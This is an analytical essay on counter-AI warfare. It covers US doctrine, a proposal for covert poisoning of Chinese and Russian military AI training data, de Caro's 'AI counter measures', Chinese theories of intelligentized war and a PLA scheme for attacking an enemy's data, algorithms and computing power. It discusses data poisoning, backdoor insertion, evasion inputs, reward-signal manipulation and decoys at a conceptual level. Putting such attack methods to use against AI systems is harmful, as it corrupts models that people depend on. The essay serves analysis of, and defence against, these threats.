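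Army specialists continued to study attacks on AI mainly to stop them. *Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks* (Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell, 2022), the source of the red-star example, paired each method of attack with ways to protect American systems. *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Bastian, 2022), an Army Cyber Institute briefing, defined adversarial AI as methods to "degrade, deny, deceive, and/or manipulate AI systems". Although this definition describes attacks, the briefing was about resilience, and its outline used "counter-AI" chiefly in headings on defence and assessment.

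### Does published doctrine cover it?

No public US doctrine is known to treat attacking enemy AI as a separate subject, but joint doctrine covers most of the methods under older names. Its guidance on military deception is about misleading enemy decision-makers. This fits a decoy that fools a recognition model well enough if a commander acts on the model's output. It fits less well when the decoy fools a weapon that selects its own targets, because no human decision-maker is deceived. The guidance on the electromagnetic spectrum covers jamming and directed-energy weapons, and the guidance on cyberspace covers disrupting, destroying and manipulating enemy systems. A commander with the right approvals could therefore attack a computer running AI without waiting for new doctrine.

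General guidance does not resolve problems specific to AI, such as how to work out what a model has learned or how long a trick will keep working as the model is retrained. Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1, from April 2025, discusses AI explicitly, but mainly as a tool for airmen to use with care.

Calls for offensive doctrine are also evidence that it was missing. In March 2025, Chuck de Caro, a former information-warfare researcher for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, wrote in an opinion piece for C4ISRNet that the United States needed a doctrine of "AI counter measures". Three months later, Major Aaron Conti, an Army lawyer, argued in a post for the Lieber Institute that technical defences "must be paired with covert operational doctrine". Conti had good reason to cite any doctrine on attacking AI that he knew of, but the closest he came was "preparation of the environment", a special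 operations term for gaining access and shaping conditions before a possible operation. Neither man would necessarily know about classified guidance, or be free to mention it.

Public statements from 2026 have not clarified the US position on attacking enemy AI. Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was worried about the weaponisation of models and held the companies that make them partly responsible for protecting them, which is again a matter of defence.

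The Army has a project in development that would use AI to attack enemy computer networks. Biddle obtained documents in which Army Cyber Command described plans for a platform codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE (*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, 2026). Its AI agents would move through enemy networks on their own, "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". This would be counter-AI warfare if the Army sent the agents against computers running the enemy's AI, but the reported aim is to disable computer systems regardless of what they run. The documents went to potential contractors, so they are evidence that the Army wants such a weapon, not that it has a working one.

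### Covert data poisoning under Title 50

Conti's post is the most developed of the proposals. He argues on legal and strategic grounds that the United States should use covert action to corrupt the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI before a war starts, so that drones built to recognise American vehicles misidentify them. He reports no such operation, and he notes in a disclaimer that the views are his own.

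The legal argument depends on two parts of the US Code, the collection of federal statutes. Title 50 covers war and national defence, including intelligence. It defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role. The president must first approve covert action in a written finding and must notify Congress, normally through its intelligence committees. Title 10 governs the armed forces. Title 10 operations go through the military chain of command and don't require a finding, and the armed services committees oversee them. The definition of covert action excludes traditional military activities, even secret ones.

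The boundary between Title 10 and Title 50 is not always clear. The 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, which Conti cites as a precedent, used military forces in an operation under Title 50. In 2018, Congress provided that clandestine military operations in cyberspace count as traditional military activities, so the armed forces might be able to hack into a training database and corrupt it under Title 10, without a finding. Title 50 matters more if an intelligence agency runs the operation or a recruited insider delivers the corrupted data.

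Conti is probably right that data poisoning can fit the very broad definition of covert action. A Pentagon manual he also cites is weaker support. It lets defence intelligence units exploit foreign military technology, but he concedes that it defines no specific cyber techniques, and permission to study a foreign weapon doesn't clearly include permission to sabotage it. A finding can authorise interference in another country's laboratories under American law, but it doesn't make that interference lawful under international law. Because the law of armed conflict isn't binding in peacetime, Conti treats it then as a guide to good policy.

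**Access** to the enemy's data is the hardest practical problem. Painting stars on vehicles avoids it because the enemy photographs the vehicles itself, but Conti wants to corrupt the data at its source. He considers an engineer secretly working for the United States inside the enemy's AI programme the most effective route, but also the hardest and riskiest. He lists foreign laboratories, universities, contractors and data repositories as other ways in. He says this is "not hypothetical" and cites the fact that over 90% of Chinese doctoral students in AI who come to the United States stay afterwards, but those who stay are the least likely to be handling training data in a Chinese military laboratory.

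Conti calls data poisoning relatively cheap for the attacker and costly for the defender. That may be true of leaving corrupted files on the open internet, but it is probably not true of recruiting an engineer in a weapons laboratory, which is among the most expensive and dangerous kinds of spying. He also expects China and Russia to vet their data and watch for odd behaviour in their models. He warns that the United States is especially exposed to retaliation because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data.

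Feedback, or how an attacker would learn whether the poisoning had worked, gets much less attention in the post. Suppose an unpoisoned model misses 10% of American vehicles and a poisoned one misses 30%. Over 20 encounters, the unpoisoned model will miss five or more vehicles about 4% of the time, and the poisoned model about 76% of the time. Even in this favourable case, an attacker who looks for five or more misses will overlook a successful poisoning about one time in four. The attacker would also need to know the unpoisoned model's normal miss rate and be sure that the software had examined each vehicle. In peacetime the attacker may have nothing to observe, because a drone that recognises a tank has no reason to react visibly.

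An insider could solve this by testing the finished model, at further risk of discovery. Without one, American commanders would go to war not knowing whether the corrupted data had reached the enemy's model, or whether retraining had since removed its effect. They could safely treat any benefit as a bonus, but it would be reckless to send a column down a road on the assumption that the drones overhead could not see it. Conti rightly rejects the claim that corrupted data will "ensure misidentification" and says instead that it may raise the likelihood.

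He also sees a benefit in distrust, because an enemy who doubts its targeting software may go back to slower human decisions. But the enemy would have to suspect poisoning, and would then start checking its data. A hidden flaw works best while the enemy trusts the model. If distrust is the aim, a convincing rumour might create much of it without any actual poisoning.

### Ruses, perfidy and software

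The law of armed conflict permits ruses, which mislead an enemy without abusing legal protections. Standard examples are camouflage, decoys, fake radio traffic and false information. Perfidy means inviting the enemy to believe that the law entitles someone to protection, with the intention of betraying that belief. A soldier commits perfidy by pretending to surrender and then shooting the person who comes to accept, or by posing as a civilian to get close enough to kill. The 1977 treaty that gives the best-known definition prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. The United States has not joined that treaty, but it accepts a prohibition on killing or wounding by perfidy.

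Conti discusses distinction (attacking only military targets), proportionality and necessity, but not perfidy. The omission matters because his proposal depends on misclassification, and its legality may depend on which wrong label the model gives. If poisoned software labels an American howitzer "empty field", the deception resembles camouflage and is almost certainly a lawful ruse. If it labels the howitzer "ambulance", the enemy may hold fire because the law protects ambulances, and a crew that used this protection to fire first would be committing perfidy or something close to it. The label "civilian truck" raises a similar problem, but "decoy" does not, because no rule protects decoys.

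It is unsettled whether software can hold a belief that an attacker could betray. The attack is probably better read as deceiving the people who programmed the drone to spare ambulances, since it exploits their respect for the law, though one could argue that no person is deceived when a drone decides alone. If such attacks became common, armies would have a reason to stop programming that restraint into their weapons, which would put real ambulance crews in more danger.

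Making civilian objects look military can be just as serious. Painting red stars on civilian cars, as in the earlier example, is a problem more because it exposes civilians to attack than because it is perfidy. Conti recognises that a corrupted model might cause harm later and proposes triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. The proposal is sensible, but it requires precise control over a model that the attacker may never have seen. He also warns that an enemy whose corrupted AI kills civilians may blame the United States. The accusation would be at least partly fair if American poisoning had caused the error.

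### "AI counter measures"

De Caro's article for C4ISRNet is about China and offers four approaches, which differ greatly in how well they would work.

De Caro's first proposal is to pollute the data that large language models learn from. He compares this to chaff, the foil strips that Allied bombers dropped in the Second World War to fill German radar screens with false echoes. The United States could give weapons ambiguous names, so that a Chinese analyst who searched for a new fighter would find something else. He suggests "Stormy Daniels" for the next American fighter. The United States could also flood the internet with misleading content. This requires no access beyond the public internet, but it assumes that Chinese military models learn from that material without filtering it. De Caro expects even isolated networks to pick it up when they update from online sources.

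De Caro's own examples suggest that an odd nickname does not hide an aircraft. He notes that a search for "Flying Prostitute" turns up the B-26 bomber and that "Tonopah" with "Goatsucker" turns up the F-117 stealth fighter. Language models also use the surrounding words to tell one meaning from another, so an article about the engine and radar of "Stormy Daniels" would soon be recognisable as one about an aeroplane. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents can plant a backdoor, which makes deliberate poisoning through public text more plausible than de Caro could have known. But those documents taught the model one consistent response to one trigger, and there is much less evidence that general clutter would work.

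An attacker could get some feedback by questioning public Chinese models, but this would not show whether the military's versions had the same flaw. The British could learn much faster whether chaff worked, by counting the bombers that came home. Polluting the internet would also affect American models, which learn from much of the same text.

The second approach uses Conway's law, the observation that organisations design systems that mirror their own lines of communication. De Caro adds that the more dogmatic the designers, the easier their design is to sabotage. He proposes that an expert on the PLA's culture lead a team of computer scientists in imitating its habits, building a similar system and looking for weaknesses. The team would need no access to the real system at first, but could only guess at its flaws. De Caro's evidence is the failure of Google's Gemini image generator in February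 2024, but users noticed that failure because Gemini was open to the public, which a PLA targeting model would not be. Under the same heading, de Caro recalls wartime plans to kill German scientists and the assassinations of Iranian ones, and suggests that AI advances which become existential threats "may be dealt with in similar fashion". Killing researchers would not exploit a design flaw, as the rest of this approach aims to do, and a standing US executive order prohibits assassination.

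The third approach is to exploit the biases of China's leaders. De Caro argues that Hitler's hatred of "Jewish physics" held back the German atomic bomb, and that Xi Jinping's hurry to modernise the PLA by 2027 may similarly damage its AI. This approach relies on the enemy making mistakes. It gives an attacker no action to take and offers no way to tell an American success from an ordinary Chinese failure. De Caro also reads Xi's word "informatization" as meaning AI, although Chinese theorists use it for networked warfare and have a separate term, "intelligentization", for AI. *PLA Daily*'s 2026 warning about models that alter facts to suit their users' biases supports his idea better than anything he cites, because it identifies a mechanism.

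The fourth is to attack the hardware. De Caro notes that the pumps and valves that cool data centres are usually unprotected. He says high-power microwave weapons can burn out a drone's electronics at about three miles. He hopes the gyrotron, a powerful microwave source of Soviet origin, could disable a particular chip from further away, but admits that this is theoretical and that nobody has fielded such a weapon. The attacker has to get a weapon within range, but can tell more easily than with the other three approaches whether the attack worked, because a drone falls or a data centre goes dark. This approach is also the least specific to AI. Cutting the power to a commercial data centre could stop hospital records as well as targeting software, so the attacker would have to weigh that harm against the military gain.

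### Is centralised command a weakness?

Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, recommend attacking the PLA's decision-making. Bassler was a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, and Noon had worked there. They argue that the PLA seeks highly centralised decision-making for intelligentized warfare, its term for a coming form of war in which AI is central, and that this centralisation could make it vulnerable. They want the United States to study how to attack enemy command systems, and expect this to reveal weaknesses in American ones too.

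Centralisation raises the chance of a collapse without necessarily raising the average damage. If every sensor feeds one system and every unit depends on its output, a single corrupted assessment can mislead the whole force. But if an attack has a 30% chance of disabling any command post, an enemy with one post has a 30% chance of losing everything, while an enemy with ten posts that fail independently loses three on average and almost never all ten. The expected loss is 30% of command capacity in both cases. A single centre is also easier to guard, and its staff can compare reports from the whole front, which makes some decoys easier to spot. A centralised enemy is therefore most attractive to an attacker who needs one decisive failure at a chosen moment.

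Bassler and Noon assume that an attacker can reach the command network or the information that feeds it, but they do not explain how. They also infer the weakness from the work of Chinese theorists, and they acknowledge that these writings were not authoritative and that the PLA had adopted neither a definition of intelligentization nor a formal plan for it. An attacker would first have to find out whether the PLA had built the centralised system that the theorists described. Late or contradictory orders and units falling back on radio and paper might indicate that an attack had worked, but ordinary confusion produces the same signs, and a clever opponent could fake them.

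The difference from the United States has also narrowed. In 2019, Wager expected American forces to benefit from giving junior leaders more freedom, and the 2021 commission wanted to keep "mission command", in which subordinates decide for themselves how to carry out a commander's intent. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that by 2026 US Central Command was using Anthropic's model Claude through the Maven Smart System in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. A force can delegate decisions to hundreds of junior officers and still give them all the same software. If that software is wrong, their independence helps only if some of them have other information and are willing to trust it over the software.

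## Why do Chinese theorists make enemy judgment a main target?

Chinese military writers discussed breaking an enemy's decision-making long before any army put a language model in a command post. Their reasons come partly from a theory that each period of history has its own form of war, and that what the two sides compete to control changes with it. In the next form, they expect the two sides to compete for control of the ability to think and decide better than the enemy. The enemy's thinking therefore becomes a target, whether a person or a machine does it.

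### Forms of war and their supremacies

An article in *PLA Daily* (2019) defines a form of war as a historical stage that differs from others mainly in the technology of its principal weapons. A new form begins when equipment, the organisation of forces and the way commanders use them have all changed fundamentally. The four forms so far, according to the article, are war with cold weapons such as swords, war with firearms, mechanized war and informatized war.

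The idea has Marxist roots. In *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, Puranen and Kukkola (2025) compare Chinese and Russian writing from 2014 to 2024. They explain that Chinese theorists see the form of war as a product of material conditions, to which an army must adapt to win. The leaders of the Communist Party and the PLA decide which form officially prevails and base military strategy partly on that decision.

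In 2020 Xi Jinping listed mechanization, informatization and intelligentization as steps in modernizing the PLA. Mechanized war depends on tanks, ships and aircraft, and informatized war on sensors, networks and precision weapons. Intelligentized war, which comes next, centers on AI. According to Wang and colleagues, the steps come in this order because a military first acquires modern weapons, then uses information technology to collect their data and connect them, and ends up with so much data that it needs AI to manage it.

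Each form of war has a matching kind of supremacy. In mechanized war, armies competed for superior firepower and manoeuvre and for control of the land, sea or air. In informatized war, they compete for information supremacy, which means having a clearer and more current picture of the battlefield than the enemy and disrupting the enemy's own picture. In intelligentized war, they compete for 制智权 (*zhizhiquan*), which Puranen and Kukkola translate as "supremacy of intelligence". "Intelligence" here means the ability to think, not information gathered by spies. A side gains this supremacy by having better algorithms and more and better data than its enemy, and by disrupting the thinking of the people in the enemy's command system.

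In this theory, the side that acts first on a good picture of the battlefield has the advantage, because both sides may now have one. An article in *PLA Daily* (2021) supports this with figures for the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), the American strategist John Boyd's model of decision-making. The author estimates that a loop took about three days in the 1991 Gulf War, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, the author says, drones found and struck targets almost simultaneously. The author concludes that decisions based only on a commander's experience are now too slow. These figures probably exaggerate the trend, because finding and hitting one vehicle with a drone is a much smaller task than running an air campaign from a headquarters.

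Speed here is relative to the enemy's, which is why the definition includes disrupting the enemy. If two armies each need ten minutes to get from seeing a target to firing at it, one can become twice as fast as the other by halving its own time. It can also do so by making the enemy take twenty minutes, for instance by giving the enemy's staff a reason to check every report by hand. Slowing the enemy may take far fewer resources, and the side with the worse AI can do it too.

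Some authors put more weight on building their own side's capabilities than on disrupting the enemy's. An article in *PLA Daily* (2020) argues that a military gains supremacy of intelligence through advantages in data, computing power and algorithms. Its author writes that informatized war has a "human in the loop", while intelligentized war has "data in the loop" and begins as a contest for control of data.

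### From paralysed networks to paralysed judgment

Chinese theorists were interested in disruption before they were interested in AI. In their writing on informatized war, they describe an enemy force as an operational system (作战体系), a network that connects sensors, command posts and weapons. The aim is to make this system collapse or stop working by striking its critical nodes and disrupting the flow of information, without having to destroy every unit. An attacker can use missiles, cyberattacks, jamming or psychological pressure.

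Dahm (2020), in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, breaks the plan into two steps. The PLA would first crash the enemy's information networks and then destroy the disconnected units with long-range precision weapons. If the first step worked well enough, much of the second might be unnecessary. In the artillery example, the army would lose a twentieth of its view if one of its twenty drones were shot down, but with every drone still flying, it would lose nearly the whole view if the software that merges their feeds were disabled.

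AI changes which node is the most valuable target. The Chinese writers Dahm read regard decision-making as the bottleneck in the OODA loop. When machines can find targets and fire within seconds, most of the remaining delay lies in deciding what to do, so attacking judgment hits the slowest part of the system. Dahm therefore treats intelligentized warfare as an extension of existing Chinese strategy. He thinks its ultimate goal is "cognitive advantage", the ability to adapt one's own system faster than the enemy can.

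Dahm also disputes the belief that the PLA depends on tight central control. Bassler and Noon partly based their advice to attack Chinese command systems on that belief. Dahm writes that the PLA expects to build command into its system design and its plans before a war, so that units can carry on when they lose contact. If he is right, Chinese theorists have tried to protect their own force against the kind of paralysis they want to inflict, though this protection is untested in a major war.

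Some Chinese theorists also target enemy judgment because they believe that people decide wars, however good the machines become. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, surveyed 52 Chinese articles from October 2017 to December 2020 for CNA, an American research organisation. Many of the writers held this belief, which comes from Marxist and Maoist teaching. On that view, destroying robots is only a means of influencing the people who command them. One writer added that human ingenuity would find ways to degrade, control and destroy intelligent weapons.

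China's view of its own position probably matters too. The military scholars Dahm cites all believed that China was well behind the United States in military AI. An army that expects to face better AI than its own has a reason to make that AI, or its users, unreliable.

### Commanders, populations and machines

Cognitive domain operations (认知域作战) is the Chinese term for action against the perception, judgment and will of enemy leaders, troops and populations. In *Cognitive Domain Operations*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2019) called the concept the next generation of psychological warfare and noted that its targets range from public opinion in peacetime to decisions in war. Naganuma (長沼), in *中国人民解放軍が想定する認知域作戦の特徴*, a Japanese study of the PLA's concept, draws on *PLA Daily* and similar sources to define it more fully as selecting, shaping and transmitting information to influence judgment, change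 perceptions and win people over. Ideally, the enemy gives in with little or no fighting.

Articles on the subject often run together three targets that an attacker would have to approach in different ways.

Attacks on **commanders** aim to make them decide wrongly or late. Puranen and Kukkola identify top-level decision-makers as the main targets of cognitive domain operations. Iida, in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, quotes writers who want to weaken commanders' ability to decide and will to resist. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found writers who discussed a more far-fetched idea, injecting thoughts into an enemy's brain with electrical signals. One of them repeated a story from unnamed media that American forces had used a brain-control weapon to make Iraqi insurgents surrender in 2007. There is no good evidence that such a weapon exists, and the story is a reason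 to be careful with the more futuristic parts of this literature. Takagi (2026), in *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan*, concludes that directly manipulating senior decision-makers remains largely theoretical.

Operations against **populations** aim to weaken public support for a war. Because they target people, they are not counter-AI warfare. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes *PLA Daily* articles that propose using deepfakes and tailoring messages to their targets, as advertisers do with browsing histories and shopping records. This branch has gone furthest in practice. Taiwan's National Security Bureau reported a sharp rise in Chinese disinformation and automated accounts in 2025.

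When the target is a **machine**, the aim is to make it produce a wrong output. The writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey expected militaries to falsify, block and manipulate the data that enemy systems depend on. They counted this as cognitive warfare because it slows the enemy's reactions and causes errors of judgment. One writer stretched the category to include taking over a drone's controls, which doesn't change anyone's mind. An early example was an attack on a Russian air base in Syria, in which the defenders used electronic warfare to take control of six of the 13 attacking drones. The writer called this a prototype of "attacking the mind and controlling the brain".

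Other Chinese authors use a narrower definition. In the articles that Takagi reviewed, cognitive domain operations target people. That definition covers corrupting a model that advises a commander, but not one that steers a missile on its own. When a Chinese article recommends attacking enemy cognition, the term may therefore refer to a forged video, a threat to a general's family or a poisoned data set, and only the last of these is clearly aimed at AI.

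A Chinese concept for capturing Taipei combines the cognitive attack with the older attack on the operational system. Small Wars Journal's *China's New Vision for Capturing Taipei* (2026) reports that the concept, "all-domain megacity incapacitation warfare", appeared in the March 2025 issue of *Military Art*, a restricted journal that China's Central Military Commission oversees. According to Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2026), in *Total War on Taipei*, the attackers would cut the city off from help, break its operational system and collapse its "cognitive cohesion" to destroy the Taiwanese people's will to fight. They stress that the concept is not yet doctrine. Because it appeared in a restricted journal, it is less likely than a newspaper article to be propaganda for foreign readers. However, it is weak evidence of a plan to attack AI, because its stated objective is to break the population's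 will.

### Hybrid intelligence

The distinction between commanders and machines is harder to keep when the two decide together, a form of command that Chinese authors call hybrid intelligence (混合智能). In one version that Puranen and Kukkola describe, the commander sets broad objectives, the software offers several plans, and the commander picks one and develops it. Xu Chunlei and two co-authors, whose article Iida summarises, see today's command software as an external tool of the human brain, but expect future systems to become an extension of the brain, a fused "command brain".

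Attacking the model can also undermine the commander's decision. If false data leads the software to leave out the best plan, the commander will choose among worse ones. This can happen even when the commander reasons well and no one has deceived them directly.

Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose a commander working alone makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, then starts using a model whose advice is wrong only 10% of the time. If the commander follows the good advice and corrects half of the model's mistakes, 5% of decisions are wrong. If an attack then raises the model's error rate to 50% and the commander still corrects half of the mistakes, 25% of decisions are wrong, which is worse than the commander did alone. Switching the model off would bring the rate back to 20%, still four times what it was before the attack. A skilled attacker would also make the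 false advice plausible, so that the commander caught fewer than half of the mistakes.

An attacker can also target the commander, and whether the commander or the AI is more vulnerable may depend on the level of command. Yuan Yun and two co-authors at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, also in Iida's survey, would give AI the central role in fast tactical decisions such as air and missile defence. They would give it some authority in campaign planning and leave strategic decisions, such as when to start and end combat, to people. Against an enemy who divided decisions this way, an attacker would target the AI in an air defence battle, where no one has time to check it, and the leaders when they were deciding whether to keep fighting. In campaign planning, where people and AI share authority, a single piece of false data could mislead both the AI and the staff.

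PLA writers know that their own commanders would be vulnerable too. Wang and colleagues cite a warning about "information cocoons", in which users see only the information and explanations that an AI system presents. Another article they cite predicts that AI will change the fog of war but won't remove it. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make decisions, deploy forces and handle surprises. These officers have the most to gain from software that advises them, but are probably the least likely to notice when it is wrong. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no article that proposed AI as a remedy for these failings, but Wang and colleagues think the PLA may eventually use more advanced AI this way.

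### How prominent is the idea?

Puranen and Kukkola reduce Chinese thinking about AI and war to six core assumptions:

1. Unmanned and increasingly autonomous weapons will do more of the fighting.
2. AI will transform the operational systems that connect sensors to weapons, and will help commanders decide.
3. Flexible groups of people and small unmanned systems will gradually replace large, expensive platforms.
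4. War will expand into the cognitive domain, with supremacy of intelligence as its focal point.
5. War will also go on below the threshold of open fighting, through economic, cyber and psychological pressure.
6. AI will change the nature of military power, and an early lead could let China overtake the United States.

The fourth assumption makes enemy judgment a target in battle, and the fifth extends this to peacetime. The other four are mostly about how AI will help the side that has it.

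Takagi's review of *PLA Daily* shows a similar balance. Of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the newspaper published in 2023, 132 dealt with the military use of AI. Forty of these covered decision-making, 27 unmanned weapons, 14 cognitive domain operations and ten situational awareness (understanding what is happening on the battlefield). Some of the rest discussed training, logistics or weapons development.

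Cognitive domain operations account for about 11% of the articles on AI and 4% of all the articles. These figures overstate the attention to counter-AI warfare, because Takagi was counting ways for the PLA to use AI, and an article about spreading disinformation with a language model also counts as cognitive domain operations. Most of the articles on decision-making concern faster or better Chinese decisions. But a count of topics doesn't measure importance, and an article on unmanned weapons may also discuss how to deceive the enemy's unmanned weapons.

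Pollpeter and Kerrigan found more emphasis on cognitive warfare, reporting that writers saw it as an important part of intelligent warfare and in some cases the most important part. The difference may come from how the articles were chosen. They searched for "intelligent warfare" and "military intelligentization", which would favour broad visions of the future, while Takagi included every theoretical article from one year. His later analysis, which added articles from 2024, again found that practical uses dominated and that the cognitive articles were mainly about mass persuasion. Enemy judgment is therefore a main target in the theory of intelligentized war, but everyday PLA writing about AI is mainly about practical uses.

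### Disagreements and the official position

Chinese theorists disagree about whether intelligentized war is a new form of war. Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University argues that it is, because AI will replace the human brain in making calculations, much as machines replaced handcraft in the industrial age. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the PLA Army Infantry College call it the highest form of informatized war. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering thinks the answer depends on how far AI develops. Iida, who describes all three views, finds no author who expects AI to have only a minor effect.

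Chinese theorists also disagree about how far machines should take over command. Most of the writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey wanted people to stay in charge, especially of strategy, but a minority expected machines to replace them completely because war would become too fast and complex. Chinese writers also have no settled term for joint human and machine decisions. In a 2021 book that Puranen and Kukkola cite, Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng expected an early phase, in which AI does routine tasks, to peak by 2030. A developed phase, with drones acting increasingly outside human control, would follow around the 2050s. In a final phase, for which they gave no date, AI would command whole formations.

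China's official position is more cautious than much of this debate. Puranen and Kukkola report that the country's current military strategic guidelines still define the prevailing form of war as informatized. The official English version of the 2019 defence white paper describes war as evolving towards informatized warfare, with intelligent warfare "on the horizon". Dahm argues that the Chinese text describes an evolution within informatized warfare. The official translation is closer to the Chinese on that point than Dahm's reading is, but the Chinese text goes a little further on AI, describing the first signs of intelligentized war as already visible. Naganuma notes that the white paper contains nothing comparable on cognitive warfare.

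Later texts combine the two forms, as in the phrase "informatized local wars with intelligentized characteristics" from a *PLA Daily* article on staff officers (2023). *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization* (Chai and Hsieh, 2024), a December 2024 study from a Taiwanese defence institute, still described a change of the guideline from winning informatized wars to winning intelligentized ones as a future possibility.

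Mayer (2025) disagrees in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, and sees the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* as a decisive turn in doctrine because it makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. But that book is a National Defense University textbook, so it is good evidence of what the PLA teaches its officers and weaker evidence that the leadership has changed its guidelines.

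The war in Iran has added to the pressure for a change. In April 2026 a *PLA Daily* commentary said that AI-driven warfare had reached a "turning point", Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*. The commentary called the war the first in which a military had used AI at every stage of operations, from analysing intelligence to assessing results, and urged the PLA to adopt AI faster. If Chinese leaders do decide that intelligentized war is the form to prepare for, Iida expects the decision to appear in a document such as a defence white paper or a report to a Party congress.

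## How do Chinese military writers propose to attack enemy AI?

Chinese theorists writing about enemy judgment mostly say little about how to attack the software that supports it. *PLA Daily* published a more practical scheme in May 2025, in a series called Intelligentized Warfare Panorama. *Defense One* summarised it in English that November without naming its authors or their units, so readers of the summary cannot tell whether the scheme came from a staff college, a laboratory or an operational command.

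The scheme divides an enemy's AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and calls attacking all three at once the surest way to "break intelligence". Pollpeter and Kerrigan had already found Chinese writers stressing the same three as foundations of intelligent warfare, so the scheme seems to turn a familiar list of what the PLA's own AI needs into a list of targets. The focus on AI itself was newer. In July 2021, a *PLA Daily* article on fighting unmanned forces defined the task as protecting against and countering their reconnaissance, jamming and strikes. The article treated the drone as the target, while the 2025 scheme targets what the drone's AI has learned and the sensor data it receives.

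### Attacks on data

The scheme's "counter-data operations" combine two attacks. The first is data poisoning, which has to happen before the enemy finishes training the model, so probably in peacetime. The second distorts what the sensors report during a battle, either with junk data or by changing the signatures of vehicles. Coatings and emitters can give one vehicle the radar, heat and visual profile of another, and the scheme also includes imitating the vibration of the other vehicle's engine.

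Engine vibration matters because some radars can detect the small, regular movements that a running engine causes in a vehicle's body, and a plywood tank doesn't move that way. A decoy that matches several signatures can also defeat attempts to expose it by comparing different kinds of sensor. If a decoy has an independent 60% chance of fooling each of three sensors, it will fool all three only 22% of the time. If better coatings and emitters raise each chance to 90%, it will fool all three 73% of the time. However, a decoy with a heater, a transmitter and a motor costs far more than painted plywood.

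### Attacks on algorithms

The authors propose attacking algorithms with logic tricks and crafted inputs that exploit a model's weak spots. These would include the evasion attacks described earlier. The authors also want to break the AI's "reward" signals so that it wastes time on fruitless searches. A reward is a score from which some AI systems learn. Designers award points for results they want, such as finding a target, and the training program adjusts the system's weights so that it earns more points.

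Defense One does not explain how an attacker would break this signal. To corrupt the score itself, an attacker would need influence over the system while it is still learning. Once the engineers fix the weights, the system no longer learns from a score, but an attacker can still exploit the behaviour it learned from that score.

An invented example shows how defenders might cause a fruitless search. Suppose a planning program sends drones wherever it calculates a gun is most likely to be, and it gives one wood a 50% chance of hiding a gun. If a gun is there, a drone flying over has a 60% chance of spotting it. After one pass that finds nothing, the chance that the wood hides a gun falls to 29%, and after a second to 14%, so the program should send the drones elsewhere. The wood is in fact empty, but the defenders then switch on a transmitter there. If the program treats such a signal as four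 times as likely when a gun is present as when none is, the chance rises to 39%. The defenders could repeat this until the program, or the person supervising it, learned to ignore the transmitter.

Other PLA analysts describe joint operations as a contest between algorithms. They urge planners to test how the enemy's algorithms make decisions, scramble the signals that guide drone swarms, and manoeuvre in ways that don't fit the patterns the enemy's systems have learned. Unexpected manoeuvre is probably the easiest because it requires only a guess about the enemy's training data, though a force that moves unpredictably may also confuse its own units. Testing the algorithms is harder in peacetime, when the enemy has good reason to hide how its systems react.

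### Attacks on computing power

The scheme divides attacks on computing power into "hard-kill" and "soft-kill" methods. Hard-kill methods are physical strikes and cyberattacks on data centres and communication links. The soft-kill method is saturation with electromagnetic noise.

Noise of this kind burdens systems that analyse radar or radio signals, but it does not add to the images that a drone must process when it recognises guns with a camera and its own processor. The soft-kill method would therefore work better against a command post that merges many signals than against the individual drones that send it data.

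A 2024 study by PLA researchers, which Defense One cites without naming its authors or title, applies "soft-kill" to a different set of methods, which target data and algorithms: data pollution, reversal, backdoor insertion and adversarial attacks on machine-learning models. "Reversal" is probably a literal translation of the Chinese term for reverse-engineering a model, which would make it a form of extraction. The study may or may not be the 2024 paper by Bai, Zhang and Fang, cited by Wang and colleagues, which discusses backdoors as a danger to the PLA. All the listed methods are standard in civilian research, so the list shows that PLA researchers know the field, but not that they could plant a backdoor in a guarded American system.

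### Does it help to attack all three at once?

The case for a combined attack is that each part can disable the defence against another. Suppose a command post receives 40 alerts an hour and has enough computing power to check 60 against a second sensor. If decoys double the alerts to 80, 20 go unchecked. If an attack on the computers instead halves the number of checks to 30, ten go unchecked. If both happen, 50 go unchecked, compared with a total of 30 from the two attacks separately.

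In other combinations, one attack undermines the other. Jamming that cuts a drone's link also stops the false detections the attacker has induced from reaching the commander. A missile that destroys a data centre may destroy the copy of a model that an intelligence service spent years corrupting. An attacker also has to poison training data before a missile strike, not during it, so at most the effects of the two can coincide.

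A noisy attack, such as an overload, can also expose a quiet one. Officers who notice the overload may stop using the software, and a poisoned model then does no further harm. The combined attack therefore suits an attacker who wants to disable the enemy's AI, but one who wants the enemy to keep trusting bad advice would do better to leave the computers running.

### Decoy guns at Zhurihe

The best-known Chinese report of deceiving AI comes from an exercise at Zhurihe, a large training ground in Inner Mongolia. In Chinese exercises, Red represents the PLA and Blue plays the enemy. According to Defense One, Blue launched a night strike that appeared to destroy Red's artillery. When Blue began moving its guns to avoid return fire, the exercise's controllers stopped the fight and revealed that Red had already destroyed more than half of Blue's fire units.

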